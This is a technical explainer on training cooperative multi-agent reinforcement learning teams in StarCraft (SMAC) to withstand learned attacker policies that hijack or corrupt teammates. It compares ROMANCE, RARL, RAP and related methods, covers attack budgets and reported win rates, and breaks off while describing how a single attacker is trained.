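# Training cooperative multi-agent teams against populations of learned attackers

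## Cooperative teams and the problem of a corrupted teammate

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error to pursue a shared goal. Robot swarms and groups of self-driving cars are the usual examples of possible applications. The agents normally learn together, and each comes to rely on the others. If one breaks down, or an outsider takes over its actions, the rest may continue with a plan that works only when every agent does its part. One remedy is adversarial training, in which researchers train a second policy, the attacker, to cause this kind of failure, then train the team to withstand it, and repeat with new attackers.

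### How a team learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the expected return. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards in an episode, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now.

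Most research on corrupted teammates uses SMAC, a set of 14 small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, introduced in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019). A separate learning agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's scripted AI controls the other. On the map 2s3z, each side has two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close range. A unit sees everything within a radius of 9 but can attack only within a radius of 6, so it has to move closer to attack an enemy at the edge of its view. It can move in one of four directions, stop, attack a particular enemy or, once dead, do nothing. With five enemies, each unit has 11 actions, and the team has $11^5 = 161{,}051$ combinations of actions at every step.

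All five units receive the same reward. *Multi-Agent Policy Transfer via Task Relationship Modeling* (2022) gives it as the damage dealt at each step, plus 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for winning. Researchers report the win rate, the share of test battles in which the team kills every enemy before time runs out.

The standard formal model of such a task is the Dec-POMDP, short for decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, the paper that introduced the ROMANCE method, write it as $\langle \mathcal{N}, \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, \Omega, O, R, \gamma \rangle$. On 2s3z the symbols stand for the following:

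- $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of agents, here five.
- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states. One state $s$ records the true position and health of every unit on the map.
- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of joint actions. A joint action $\mathbf{a}$ holds one action for each agent.
- $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$ is the probability that state $s'$ follows when the team takes joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$.
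- $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, and the function $O(s, i)$ gives agent $i$ its own partial view $o_i$.
- $R(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the single reward that all agents share.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

Agent $i$ chooses its action based on its history $\tau_i$, the record of what it has seen and done so far. The task is to find the joint policy $\pi$, one policy per agent, with the highest expected return.

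Training usually takes place in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can access all the information, and this allows centralised training for decentralised execution. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines the term broadly. The learner may use the full state, the other agents' policies or a joint estimate of value, so long as each agent can later act on its own history alone. SMAC enforces this condition at test time.

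QMIX is the best-known way of doing this with action values, which are estimates of the return that follows an action. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent a network that estimates $Q_i(\tau_i, a_i)$, and a mixing network combines these into one team value $Q_{tot}$. The mixing network's weights can change with the state but are never negative, so $\partial Q_{tot} / \partial Q_i \geq 0$. Raising one agent's value therefore never lowers the team's, and when every agent picks its own best action, the team picks the joint action with the highest $Q_{tot}$. On 2s3z, this takes 55 comparisons instead of 161,051. The agents no longer need the mixing network after training. QMIX cannot represent tasks in which one agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment.

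MAPPO works on the policy directly. It extends proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes a policy in small steps towards actions that turned out better than expected. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, estimate the expected outcome with a central value function that sees information from the whole map. Only training uses this function, so the agents can still act alone afterwards. MAPPO's median win rates were 100% on 2s3z and 96.9% on the larger map MMM (for the better of two variants), against 95.3% for QMIX on both. Both maps are close to solved without an attacker, so if a team starts losing on them, the attack is the likely reason.

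### What one bad teammate does

A team's win rate with healthy teammates is a poor guide to how it performs when some of them fail. In the experiments of *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents* (2022), a group of Stalkers won by simply attacking, but lost with the same strategy once some of them had crashed and begun to act at random. Because attacking was an easy way to win with healthy teammates, training gave the agents little incentive to learn another strategy.

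A teammate controlled by an attacker can do more damage than one that fails at random. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to make one StarCraft unit take the worst actions for its team. The unit immediately walked away from its teammates, hid until they were nearly beaten, and sometimes lured some of them away with it. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the win rates of both QMIX and MAPPO from 100% to under 15%. An attacker can also do harm without controlling a unit's actions. In *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), distorting what a single Stalker sees on 2s3z lowered a QMIX team's reward and win rate.

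Yuan and colleagues show the failure in two battles on MMM, where each side has seven Marines, two Marauders and a Medivac, a flying unit that heals. Early in the fight, the attacker draws one Marauder away. The team trained with plain QMIX attacks anyway and takes heavy losses, while the team trained with ROMANCE falls back and waits for the Marauder to rejoin before fighting. Later, the attacker interferes with the Medivac, so Marines close to death get no healing. Healthy Marines in the ROMANCE team step forward to cover a dying one until the Medivac can reach it, while the QMIX team's Marines wander about the map.

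The researchers chose these scenes to illustrate their own method, so the scenes are weak evidence of how often the difference appears, though the win rates on MMM differ in the same direction. They do show that the other nine units have to learn a second plan, and to recognise when to switch to it, because nobody can restore the Marauder's lost moves.

### The team against the attacker

Ordinary training maximises the expected return $J(\pi)$. Adversarial training adds an attacker policy $\pi_{adv}$ that changes what some team members do, and it looks for

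$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\pi_{adv}} \; J(\pi, \pi_{adv}), \qquad J(\pi, \pi_{adv}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, \hat{\mathbf{a}}_t, s_{t+1})\Big].$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{a}}_t$ is the joint action that the units carry out after the attacker's changes. Suppose a team can learn to charge, which returns 100 when nobody attacks and 20 under the worst attack, or to advance cautiously, which returns 90 and 60. With ordinary training, the team learns to charge. With the max-min objective, it learns to advance cautiously, which lowers its clean performance (the return when nobody attacks) by 10 points but raises its worst-case return by 40.

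The solution guarantees that no attacker of the permitted kind can push the team below the max-min value, provided the inner minimum is a true minimum. A high score against a weak attacker is therefore little evidence of robustness. The attacker's power must also be limited, because a team can learn nothing against an attacker that overrides every unit at every step. Yuan and colleagues cap the number of actions the attacker may change in one episode at $K$, the attack budget.

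Solving the two problems at once is infeasible for tasks of this size, but each reduces to a familiar one when the other side is held fixed. If the team's policies are frozen, the team is just part of the attacker's environment. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) use this in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* to prove that a most harmful attacker always exists and that finding it is a standard reinforcement learning problem. Yuan and colleagues prove that when a deterministic attacker is frozen instead, the team faces a new Dec-POMDP with the attack built into its transitions and rewards, so QMIX applies unchanged. The policy that does best against a fixed opponent is called the best response to it.

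QMIX agents always take the action with the highest estimated value. Rashid and colleagues justify this by noting that a deterministic optimal policy exists as long as the environment is not adversarial. An attacker that adapts violates this condition. Li and colleagues point out that, as in other zero-sum games, an equilibrium in deterministic policies need not exist, and conclude that the best team policies are randomized. The condition holds again while the attacker's policy is frozen, but fails once the attacker resumes adapting.

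During training, the algorithm can tell the team which member is corrupted. During execution there is no central observer to do this, and in SMAC the agents may not use the global state or one another's observations. A unit cannot even tell a distant teammate from a dead one, since both are missing from its view. Li and colleagues borrow the term Byzantine failure for this situation, in which the healthy agents know neither which ally is compromised nor what it will do.

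Agents can then judge teammates only by their behaviour, which an attacker can exploit. On a map of four Marines against three, Li and colleagues saw a corrupted Marine walk downwards and draw two others out of the battle, which left one to face three enemies. In a better-trained team, the corrupted Marine moved forward. Two half-healthy Marines took this for help and retreated, and the enemy killed the weak ally they had left exposed.

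Li and colleagues use a network that estimates, from an agent's own history, how likely each teammate is to be corrupted. Teams that used it did about as well under attack as a comparison team that was given the true identities, which suggests that much of this information can be recovered from behaviour. However, their setting makes this easier, because the corrupted member stays the same for a whole episode and the maps are small. ROMANCE's attacker chooses its victim again at each step and attacks only a few times, so there is much less of a pattern to detect.

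### From one adversary to a population

Both the alternating scheme and the use of many attackers come from work on single robots. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) wanted policies that still work when the friction or mass of a real robot differs from the simulator's. Such errors act like extra forces on the robot, so they trained a second policy, the adversary, to push on chosen points such as a hopping robot's foot, and rewarded it with the negative of the robot's reward. Their method, RARL, alternates between improving the robot's policy against a fixed adversary and improving the adversary against a fixed robot policy. Training against a single frozen adversary would not be enough, because the robot could overfit to it.

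Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL) trained 50 policies for each task from different random starts. On four simulated robots, the RARL policies had a higher average reward than the baseline even with no disturbance, and they coped better with changes in mass and friction. RARL's best single policy beat the baseline's on two of those robots and was slightly behind on the other two, so the gain came largely from producing good policies more consistently across random starts.

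Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, then argued that one adversary is often too few. For example, a robot might be learning to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If the adversary settles on north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may topple when the wind stops. Adding a little randomness to the adversary hardly helps, because the robot then learns that the gusts cancel out. The robot should learn that a strong, steady wind could come from either side, but a single adversary of the usual kind cannot teach it that.

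Their method, RAP, keeps several adversaries with different random starting weights and draws one at random for each episode. Nothing in the objective requires the adversaries to differ, but the researchers hope that once the robot can handle one, another will gain by pushing elsewhere. To test for overfitting, they paired robots from one training run with adversaries from another. Robots trained against a single adversary did well against their own but very badly against those from another run, while robots trained against three held up in both cases. The average rewards on held-out tests, with friction values altered for different parts of the body, were as follows.

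| Simulated robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

The case for training against a population of adversaries is strong on Hopper, decent on Half-Cheetah and almost nonexistent on Ant. On Hopper, the reward peaked at about three adversaries, perhaps because each adversary gets less training when they split a fixed number of steps. Vinitsky and colleagues say they lack a convincing theory of why the extra adversaries help.

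Later work has raised doubts about both RARL and the use of many adversaries. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) lists a known weakness of RARL: the adversary can learn faster than the agent, which produces excessive disturbances and unstable training. The benefit of training against many adversaries may also depend on the task. *Learning to Contest* (2026) studied groups in which some members may become free-riders. Training against a single learned opponent, a population of four or a larger league gave statistically indistinguishable results over five training runs, and all three beat training against opponents that do not learn. These results suggest that having an opponent that adapts matters more than having many, and that the value of adding more has to be checked for each task.

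RARL appealed to team researchers because they could not list every way a teammate might fail, and RARL needs only a reward to negate. RAP's swapping test also matched the failure they feared, in which a team learns to handle one saboteur but loses to the next. Yuan and colleagues rebuilt both methods for teams as baselines for ROMANCE, and *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reused Yuan and colleagues' code to compare against all three methods. The methods could not simply be copied over to teams, though, because RARL's robot sees the same full state as its adversary, whereas a SMAC unit sees only a small circle of the map and has to cooperate with the teammate the attacker controls.

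### The procedure in outline

1. Set the attacker's powers: which team members it may reach, whether it changes their actions or their messages, and its attack budget $K$.
2. Freeze the team and train one attacker towards a best response.
3. Build a population, the set of attackers the team will face in one round. They should differ from one another, either through an evolutionary search for varied behaviour or by spreading them over levels of severity, which is how far an attacker lowers the return of a fixed, ordinarily trained team on a scale from 0 to 1.
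4. Freeze the attackers and train the team against the population.
5. Store the useful attackers in an archive, a larger collection from which the next population comes, so that the team does not forget old attacks while it learns new ones. One pass of updating the attackers, the team and the archive is a generation.
6. Repeat for many generations, watching for a team and attackers that merely chase each other in circles.
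7. Test the finished team against attackers it has never met, with budgets it did not train for, and with no attacker at all.

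## Deciding what the attacker may do and how often

The procedure starts by deciding what the attacker may do. The team learns nothing from an attacker that is too strong, and doesn't need to change its behaviour against one that is too weak.

Most attackers change the units' actions, but others corrupt what the units see. The attacker in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) sets a fixed number of entries in a unit's observation to zero. In one StarCraft example it blanks 35 entries, the number that a unit uses to see its seven teammates. During training, attackers usually see the true state of the game, which a real intruder might not. However, *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) reports effective attacks even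 for intruders that cannot read the agents' observations.

The harder choice is how much control to give the attacker. Researchers have tried capping the number of actions it can change, giving it full control of one teammate, giving it control that works only some of the time, and forbidding senseless sabotage.

### A cap on the number of changed actions

Yuan and colleagues formalise the cap as a limited policy adversary Dec-POMDP. It is an ordinary Dec-POMDP with two additions, the attack budget $K$ and an attacker policy $\pi_{adv}$. Each step of an episode runs as follows:

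1. Every team member chooses an action, which gives the joint action $\mathbf{a}$.
2. The attacker sees the true state $s$, the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ and the number $k$ of changes it has left.
3. The attacker outputs the joint action $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ that the units carry out. The next state and the reward depend on $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$, and $k$ falls by one for each action the attacker changed.

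Over the whole episode, the changes must satisfy

$$\sum_t \sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}} \mathbb{I}(\hat{a}^i_t \neq a^i_t) \leq K,$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the attacker changed agent $i$'s action at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. Once $k$ reaches zero, the attacker can do nothing and the team's own actions go through.

The number of changes the attacker has left must be part of the state because the best attack depends on it. Suppose that disrupting a Stalker now would reduce the team's reward by 5 points, and disrupting it ten steps later, in the middle of the fight, would reduce it by 20. An attacker with one change left should wait, while an attacker with eight left can do both. The pair $(s, k)$ distinguishes these two situations, which would look identical if the state recorded only the positions and health of the units.

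When Yuan and colleagues freeze the attacker and train the team, the state is again $(s, k)$, which includes the count $k$, but each unit still observes only the same partial view of $s$. A healthy unit therefore cannot tell whether the attacker has used up its budget or is saving it.

The definition lets the attacker change several units' actions in the same step, but the ROMANCE algorithm's attacker picks at most one victim per step. A budget of eight therefore lets it interfere on at most eight steps. Yuan and colleagues used budgets from 4 on a map with three Marines to 8 on 2s3z and MMM. If a battle on 2s3z lasts 60 steps, the five units take up to 300 actions, and a budget of eight covers fewer than 3% of them.

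A cap on the number of attacks suits faults that come and go, such as a dropped command or brief interference with a radio link. The designer doesn't have to assume which unit will fail, and the cap pushes the attacker to find the moments when one wrong move does the most harm. But the designer has to choose the cap, and a number that suits one map may not suit another.

Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, replace the cap with a price. Their method, MARTA, trains a policy called the Switcher, which decides at each state whether a fault occurs and which agent suffers it. The faulty agent then acts either at random or according to a policy trained to do harm. The Switcher maximises

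$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R_t + c \cdot \mathbb{I}(\text{fault at step } t)\big)\Big],$$

so it gains when the team's reward falls and pays $c$ for every fault. It is worth causing a fault only where the fault lowers the team's expected return by more than $c$. In Traffic Junction, a game in which cars cross a road network, the trained Switcher concentrated its faults at intersections and at the points where cars enter or leave.

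A cap on the attacker's changes and a penalty for each change put different pressure on the team. An attacker with a cap has no reason to leave changes unused. With a penalty, once the team learns to absorb a certain fault, causing it no longer gains the Switcher enough to offset the penalty, so the Switcher has to look for other faults. The drawback is that the penalty $c$ is in units of reward, which makes it harder to relate to a real failure than a cap of "eight wrong moves". Mguni and colleagues also tested a fixed budget instead of the penalty.

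### One teammate for the whole episode

An intruder who takes over a robot normally keeps control of it. Kazari and Dán (2026) model this case in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*. As in Li and colleagues' Byzantine setting, the attacker controls one team member for the whole episode, and the others do not know which. Li and colleagues assume the attacker does as much harm as it can, while Kazari and Dán also allow attackers with other aims, which the team cannot know in advance.

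In a 60-step battle on 2s3z, such an attacker chooses up to 60 actions, while a ROMANCE attacker could change eight. But it controls only one unit and cannot switch to another when the first is no longer useful. Kazari and Dán also restrict their training attackers by severity, so that the team faces mild attackers as well as severe ones.

A team that never trained against an attacker with full control does badly against one. On 2s3z, Kazari and Dán's ordinary MAPPO team won 96% of battles without an attacker and none against an attacker that simply minimised the team's reward. On the larger map MMM, with ten units a side, the ordinary team still won 46% against the same kind of attacker.

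Teams can still win under these harsh conditions. For each of ten attacks, Kazari and Dán also trained a team against that attack and told it what kind of attacker it faced. On 2s3z, these teams won between 64% and 96% of their battles, even though one of their five units was working against them. A team without advance information about the attack will usually do worse, but these win rates are evidence of how much training can help.

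### Control that works only some of the time

*Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) sets a limit between these two, which it calls a generalised attack formulation. At every step the attacker controls the victim with probability $q$, and otherwise the victim follows its usual cooperative policy. If the attacker's policy is $\rho^v$ and the victim's own policy is $\pi^v$, the victim behaves according to the mixture

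$$(1-q)\,\pi^v + q\,\rho^v.$$

Setting $q = 0$ removes the attacker, and $q = 1$ gives it full control. With $q = 0.5$, it controls about 30 steps of a 60-step battle, but it cannot choose which ones, so it cannot save its interference for the decisive moment. There is also no count of remaining attacks to track.

A designer can use $q$ to adjust the damage smoothly. Kazari and Dán prove this for a fixed team in a game where everyone sees the full state. As the weight on a worst-case policy rises from 0 to 1, the team's expected return moves continuously from its best value to the lowest that the attacker can cause, so the designer can reach any level of damage in between. The probability can also represent a partial fault, such as a motor that responds to half its commands.

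The original work used two agents. Kazari and Dán adapted its method to larger teams with $q = 0.5$ and used it as a baseline. On 2s3z, the resulting team won 98% of battles without an attacker and 64% against the attackers it was trained with. It won 84% against the mildest of Kazari and Dán's fully controlling attackers, compared with 66% for their own method, but 0% and 5% against the two most severe.

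A victim that cooperates half the time is still worth relying on, so the team probably learns to work with an unreliable member, and that habit fails when the member is lost for good. Kazari and Dán attribute the failure to the attacker's fixed form, which exposes the team to too narrow a range of behaviour. One way to widen the range is to vary the attack probability during training, as Lee and colleagues do by drawing it from an interval.

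### Ruling out pointless sabotage

These limits all restrict how much the attacker can do, whereas *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) restricts the goals it may pursue. The paper addresses self-sabotage, in which an agent acts against its own interest in the underlying game because the training objective rewards it for hurting its partner.

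A small cooperative game illustrates the problem. The learner chooses between A and B. Its partner's options include D, which is the right reply to B, and E, which gives a reward of −1 whatever the learner does. A partner trained to minimise the learner's reward always plays E, so the learner learns nothing about whether to choose A or B.

Lauffer and colleagues add one condition: the adversarial partner's policy must be a best response to at least one policy that the learner could have played. In symbols, the partner $i$ pursues its adversarial objective $O_i$ subject to

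$$\exists\, \pi'_{-i} \;\text{ such that }\; \pi_i \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi'_{-i}),$$

where $\mathrm{BR}(\pi'_{-i})$ is the set of best responses to $\pi'_{-i}$. Option E is now out, since it is never the best reply to anything. If the learner always plays A, the partner's most harmful permitted choice is D, which teaches the learner to play B more often. The only equilibrium is for the learner to play each half the time, and this guarantees it an expected reward of at least 0.5 against any rational partner.

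This condition is hard to check directly for a neural network, so the Rational Policy Gradient algorithm builds it into training. The adversarial partner trains only to maximise its own reward, but it does so with a teammate called a manipulator. The manipulator adjusts its behaviour so that what the partner learns from it leads to poor results when the partner later plays with the learner. It does this by computing how its own actions affect the partner's next learning step. The researchers discard the manipulators after training.

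Lauffer and colleagues compared ordinary adversarial training with their version, which uses a rational adversary, in a game where two agents earn reward by collecting coins of the same colour without seeing each other's position. With ordinary adversarial training, the learner scored 0 against every partner. With the rational adversary, it scored 0.65 in training, then 0.72 and 0.88 against two new kinds of rational attack. An agent trained only with copies of itself scored 0.16 and 0.96 against the same two attacks, so training with the rational adversary removed a serious weakness to the first attack but made the agent slightly worse against the second.

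Rational Policy Gradient also finds flaws in agents that have already been trained. In the cooking game Overcooked, two identical agents scored 240 together, but the method found a partner that cut the score to 4.6 by moving counterclockwise around the kitchen. This was a sensible way to play, but the original agent relied on its partner moving clockwise, so the two got stuck, each waiting for the other to move.

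The condition is a poor fit for a team facing hijackers. It would exclude saboteurs like the StarCraft unit that Lin and colleagues saw walk off and hide, and a real intruder has no reason to be rational in this sense. The condition suits teams that will meet unfamiliar but well-meaning partners, such as people or agents from another developer. Self-sabotage is also a bigger obstacle in a two-player game, where the saboteur is half the team. On 2s3z, four healthy units remain, and Kazari and Dán's specially trained teams could still win.

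### How closely the budgets have to match

Yuan and colleagues ran two experiments on the size of the budget, both on 2s3z. In the first, they trained teams with a budget of $K = 8$ and tested them with budgets from 6 to 14, using attackers that none of the teams had faced in training. They compared these teams with teams trained by plain QMIX, by RARL, which uses a single attacker, and by RAP, which uses a population of attackers. The table shows the percentage of battles each team won.

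| Test budget $K$ | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROMANCE | 89.9 | 81.6 | 66.7 | 48.6 | 41.5 |
| RAP | 81.7 | 64.1 | 42.5 | 25.8 | 14.0 |
| RARL | 72.7 | 56.1 | 38.0 | 25.9 | 18.6 |
| Plain QMIX | 59.2 | 26.7 | 12.2 | 6.4 | 2.8 |

ROMANCE's win rate falls fairly steadily as the attacker exceeds the training budget, and at $K = 14$ it still wins about half as often as at $K = 8$. Over the same range, RAP keeps about a fifth of its win rate and plain QMIX about a tenth. The gap between ROMANCE and RAP widens from 8 points at a budget of 6 to more than 27 at 14, so the benefit of a varied population grows with the attack budget.

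The experiment cannot show how much of the decline comes from the mismatch, because fourteen changes make the battle harder even for a team trained at $K = 14$. Yuan and colleagues did not report results for such a team, which would have been the natural comparison.

In their second experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained ROMANCE teams with budgets from 6 to 10 and tested all of them at 8 to isolate the effect of a mismatch between training and test budgets. The figures are mean win rates over five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

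| Training budget $K$ | Attacked with $K = 8$ | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 71.6 ± 5.6 | 97.3 ± 1.4 |
| 7 | 76.2 ± 2.8 | 98.0 ± 1.1 |
| 8 | 81.6 ± 0.8 | 97.9 ± 1.3 |
| 9 | 84.4 ± 2.7 | 97.8 ± 1.4 |
| 10 | 80.1 ± 2.0 | 98.3 ± 0.9 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that training with too small a budget weakens the team, and that too large a budget may also weaken it because strong attackers produce a conservative team. Their results support only the first claim. The interval for 7 is entirely below the interval for 8, and training at 6 lowers performance by about 10 points. The intervals for 8, 9 and 10 all overlap, and 9 has the highest mean. Matching the budget exactly therefore makes no detectable difference, as long as the training budget is at least as large as the one the team will face.

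The last column also shows no sign of a conservative team, with clean performance between 97.3% and 98.3% for every budget. This doesn't quite prove that the teams play normally, since a slow, timid victory counts the same as a quick one in the win rate, and the rates are too close to 100% to leave much room for differences. The experiment also covers only one map and a narrow range of budgets, so it provides little evidence about training with a budget of, say, 20.

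### What a budget does not prepare a team for

A bigger worry is that training against a few changed actions may not carry over to a different kind of attacker. Kazari and Dán tested the ROMANCE models released by Yuan and colleagues on 2s3z, with one teammate under the attacker's control throughout. The table gives the percentage of battles won by these models and, from Kazari and Dán's main experiments, by an ordinary MAPPO team and by teams that trained against the specific attack and knew about it.

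| Attack on one unit | ROMANCE | Ordinary MAPPO | Trained for this attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 96 | 100 |
| Severity level 1 (mildest) | 23 | 58 | 96 |
| Severity level 2 | 8 | 11 | 94 |
| Severity level 3 | 7 | 0 | 73 |
| Severity level 4 (worst) | 5 | 0 | 73 |
| Minimises the team's reward | 5 | 0 | 75 |
| Also tries to look normal | 7 | 10 | 83 |
| Tries harder to look normal | 6 | 38 | 90 |

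ROMANCE wins 97% of battles without an attacker and between 5% and 23% with one. Kazari and Dán call the comparison "not fair" because ROMANCE was designed for attackers that can change only a limited number of actions, and they include it only for completeness. The caveat is right when judging the merits of the two methods, but it matters less to somebody deploying a team, because a real intruder will not keep to the limit used in training.

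ROMANCE does slightly better than ordinary MAPPO against the worst attacks, but much worse against the mildest attack and the one that looks most normal. The two teams use different base algorithms, however, and Kazari and Dán did not report the fair control, which would be a plain QMIX team under the same attacks. Their result shows that the protection visible in Yuan and colleagues' own tests mostly disappears when the attacker keeps control throughout the episode. Without the QMIX comparison, it does not show that ROMANCE's training made the team worse than no adversarial training.

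The team's learned plan is a plausible cause. On MMM, the ROMANCE team responded to a missing Marauder by retreating until it came back. This works when the attacker can make only a few changes, because the victim soon returns to its normal policy, but it is a bad plan when the victim never returns. Kazari and Dán report only win rates for ROMANCE, so this explanation is untested. They also did not test a team trained against full control on an attacker with a small budget.

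### Choosing a budget

The kind of control the attacker has matters far more than the exact number of actions it may change. ROMANCE lost 10 points when it was trained with a budget of 6 where 8 was needed, and at least 58 when the attacker went from changing eight actions to full control. The designer should therefore start from the failure the team is likely to meet. If commands will occasionally go wrong, a limit on the number of changed actions is the natural choice. If an agent could be captured or break down permanently, training must include permanent control. Where both are possible, the evidence favours training with both kinds of attacker over trying to cover both failures with one budget.

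When the budget is a number of changes, it is safer to set it slightly too high than too low. On 2s3z, one or two extra changes did no measurable harm, while one or two too few lowered the win rate by 5 to 10 points. A useful starting budget hurts an ordinary team badly but still lets it win some games. Yuan and colleagues' budgets left plain QMIX with win rates between 21% and 43% across six maps. An attacker that reduces the ordinary team's win rate to zero should not be rejected for that reason alone. The MAPPO team fell to zero on 2s3z under attacks that a specially trained team could survive three times in four. A better check is to train a separate team against that one attack. If that team cannot win, the attack is too strong for a team to learn anything from it.

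An attacker that is too strong can also make the team overly cautious. Mguni and colleagues expect this when the Switcher's penalty for causing a fault approaches zero, because the Switcher can then profitably cause faults everywhere and the team learns to act as if they never stop. The clearest measurements come from Kazari and Dán's tests in Level-Based Foraging, a grid game in which agents gather scattered food. They scaled clean performance so that the worst result in the comparison was about 0 and the best was 1. The ordinary team scored 0.97, the team trained with $q = 0.5$ scored 0.79, and a team trained with Li and colleagues' method against worst-case full control scored 0.59.

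The scale exaggerates the differences, and the methods differ in more than the attacker's power. Still, the order is what one would expect if stronger attackers made teams more cautious. Without an attacker, the same three teams had win rates within two points of each other on the StarCraft map 2s3z, so that measure alone would not have revealed the loss. Kazari and Dán's own team scored 1.00 in the foraging game after training on a mixture of severities that included episodes with no attacker, so strong attackers need not ruin clean performance if the team also trains without them.

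Attacks on observations also seem to work best in moderation. Lee and colleagues found that blanking a moderate number of entries worked best, and that learning suffered when attacks came too often. Yuan and colleagues leave automatically finding the best budget for each task to future work. Without an automatic method, the designer has to train teams with several budgets and compare them both under attack and on a measure of performance without attacks that can still show a decline.

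## Training one attacker

Once the attacker has a budget, it has to learn how to spend it.

### Why the team has to stand still

When the team's policies are frozen, the team is part of the attacker's environment, and the attacker's task is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a single agent in a world that follows fixed probabilities. Reinforcement learning relies on the same action in the same state leading to the same kind of result over time. If the team kept learning while the attacker trained, a forced retreat that split the team in one batch of battles might do nothing in the next.

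Yuan and colleagues write out this MDP in their first theorem. On 2s3z with a budget of eight, it has these parts:

- **State.** The pair $\bar s = (s, k)$, where $s$ is the true state of the battle and $k$ is the number of attacks left. Every episode starts with $k = 8$.
- **Actions.** The attacker names one of the five units or waits, which gives it six options.
- **Reward.** $\bar R = -R(s, \hat{\mathbf a}, s')$, the negative of the team's reward for the joint action $\hat{\mathbf a}$ that the units carry out.
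- **Transitions.** The battle moves to $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, \hat{\mathbf a})$, and $k$ falls by one if the attack changed the victim's action.

The proof first shows that, for any way of choosing victims, the attacker's expected return is the negative of the team's. This is clear when $k = 0$, since the team then plays normally. The Bellman equation, which computes a state's value from the next reward and the next state's value, extends the result to larger budgets. An MDP with bounded rewards has an optimal policy, so a best way of choosing victims exists, and standard algorithms can search for it.

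The theorem does not quite match the experiments. In the proof, each unit acts on its current observation alone, but the units that Yuan and colleagues trained have a recurrent memory, so two battles with the same $(s, k)$ can continue differently depending on the contents of that memory. The attacker's network sees only $(s, k)$ and has no memory. Adding the units' memories to the state would remove this mismatch. The mismatch probably has little practical effect, because the state already records every unit's position and health.

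### Choosing a victim, then forcing its worst move

An attacker that could rewrite the whole joint action on 2s3z would have 161,051 options at every step. ROMANCE cuts this to six by splitting the attacker into two parts:

$$\pi_{adv}(\hat{\mathbf a} \mid s, \mathbf a, k) = v(i \mid s, k)\; g(\hat{\mathbf a} \mid i, \mathbf a, k).$$

The victim selector $v$ is a small neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units, and it is the only part that learns. The function $g$ is a fixed rule that makes victim $i$ take the action with the lowest value in its own estimates:

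$$\hat a^i = \arg\min_{a^i} Q_i(\tau_i, a^i).$$

One step of an attacker's training battle runs as follows:

1. Each unit picks the action it values most.
2. The selector reads $(s, k)$ and draws either a unit or "wait".
3. If it draws a unit and $k$ is above zero, the rule replaces that unit's action with its lowest-valued one, and $k$ falls by one.
4. The units act, and the algorithm stores the state, the selector's choice and the negative of the team's reward.

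After a batch of battles, the algorithm updates the selector from the stored steps. When ROMANCE trains several attackers at once, it also adds a term that rewards them for differing from one another.

In step 3 of the pseudocode, every victim the attacker picks uses up part of its budget, whereas the theorem counts only attacks that change the victim's action. A dead unit can only do nothing, so attacking one wastes part of the budget in the pseudocode but uses none in the theorem.

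Forcing a unit to take its lowest-valued action suits QMIX well because QMIX's mixing network never lets a lower $Q_i$ raise the team's value $Q_{tot}$. The forced action therefore gives the lowest $Q_{tot}$ that changing this one unit's action can produce, and the selector has to learn only whom to attack and when. *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively* (2022) reports that picking the most vulnerable agents makes an attack with a given budget stronger.

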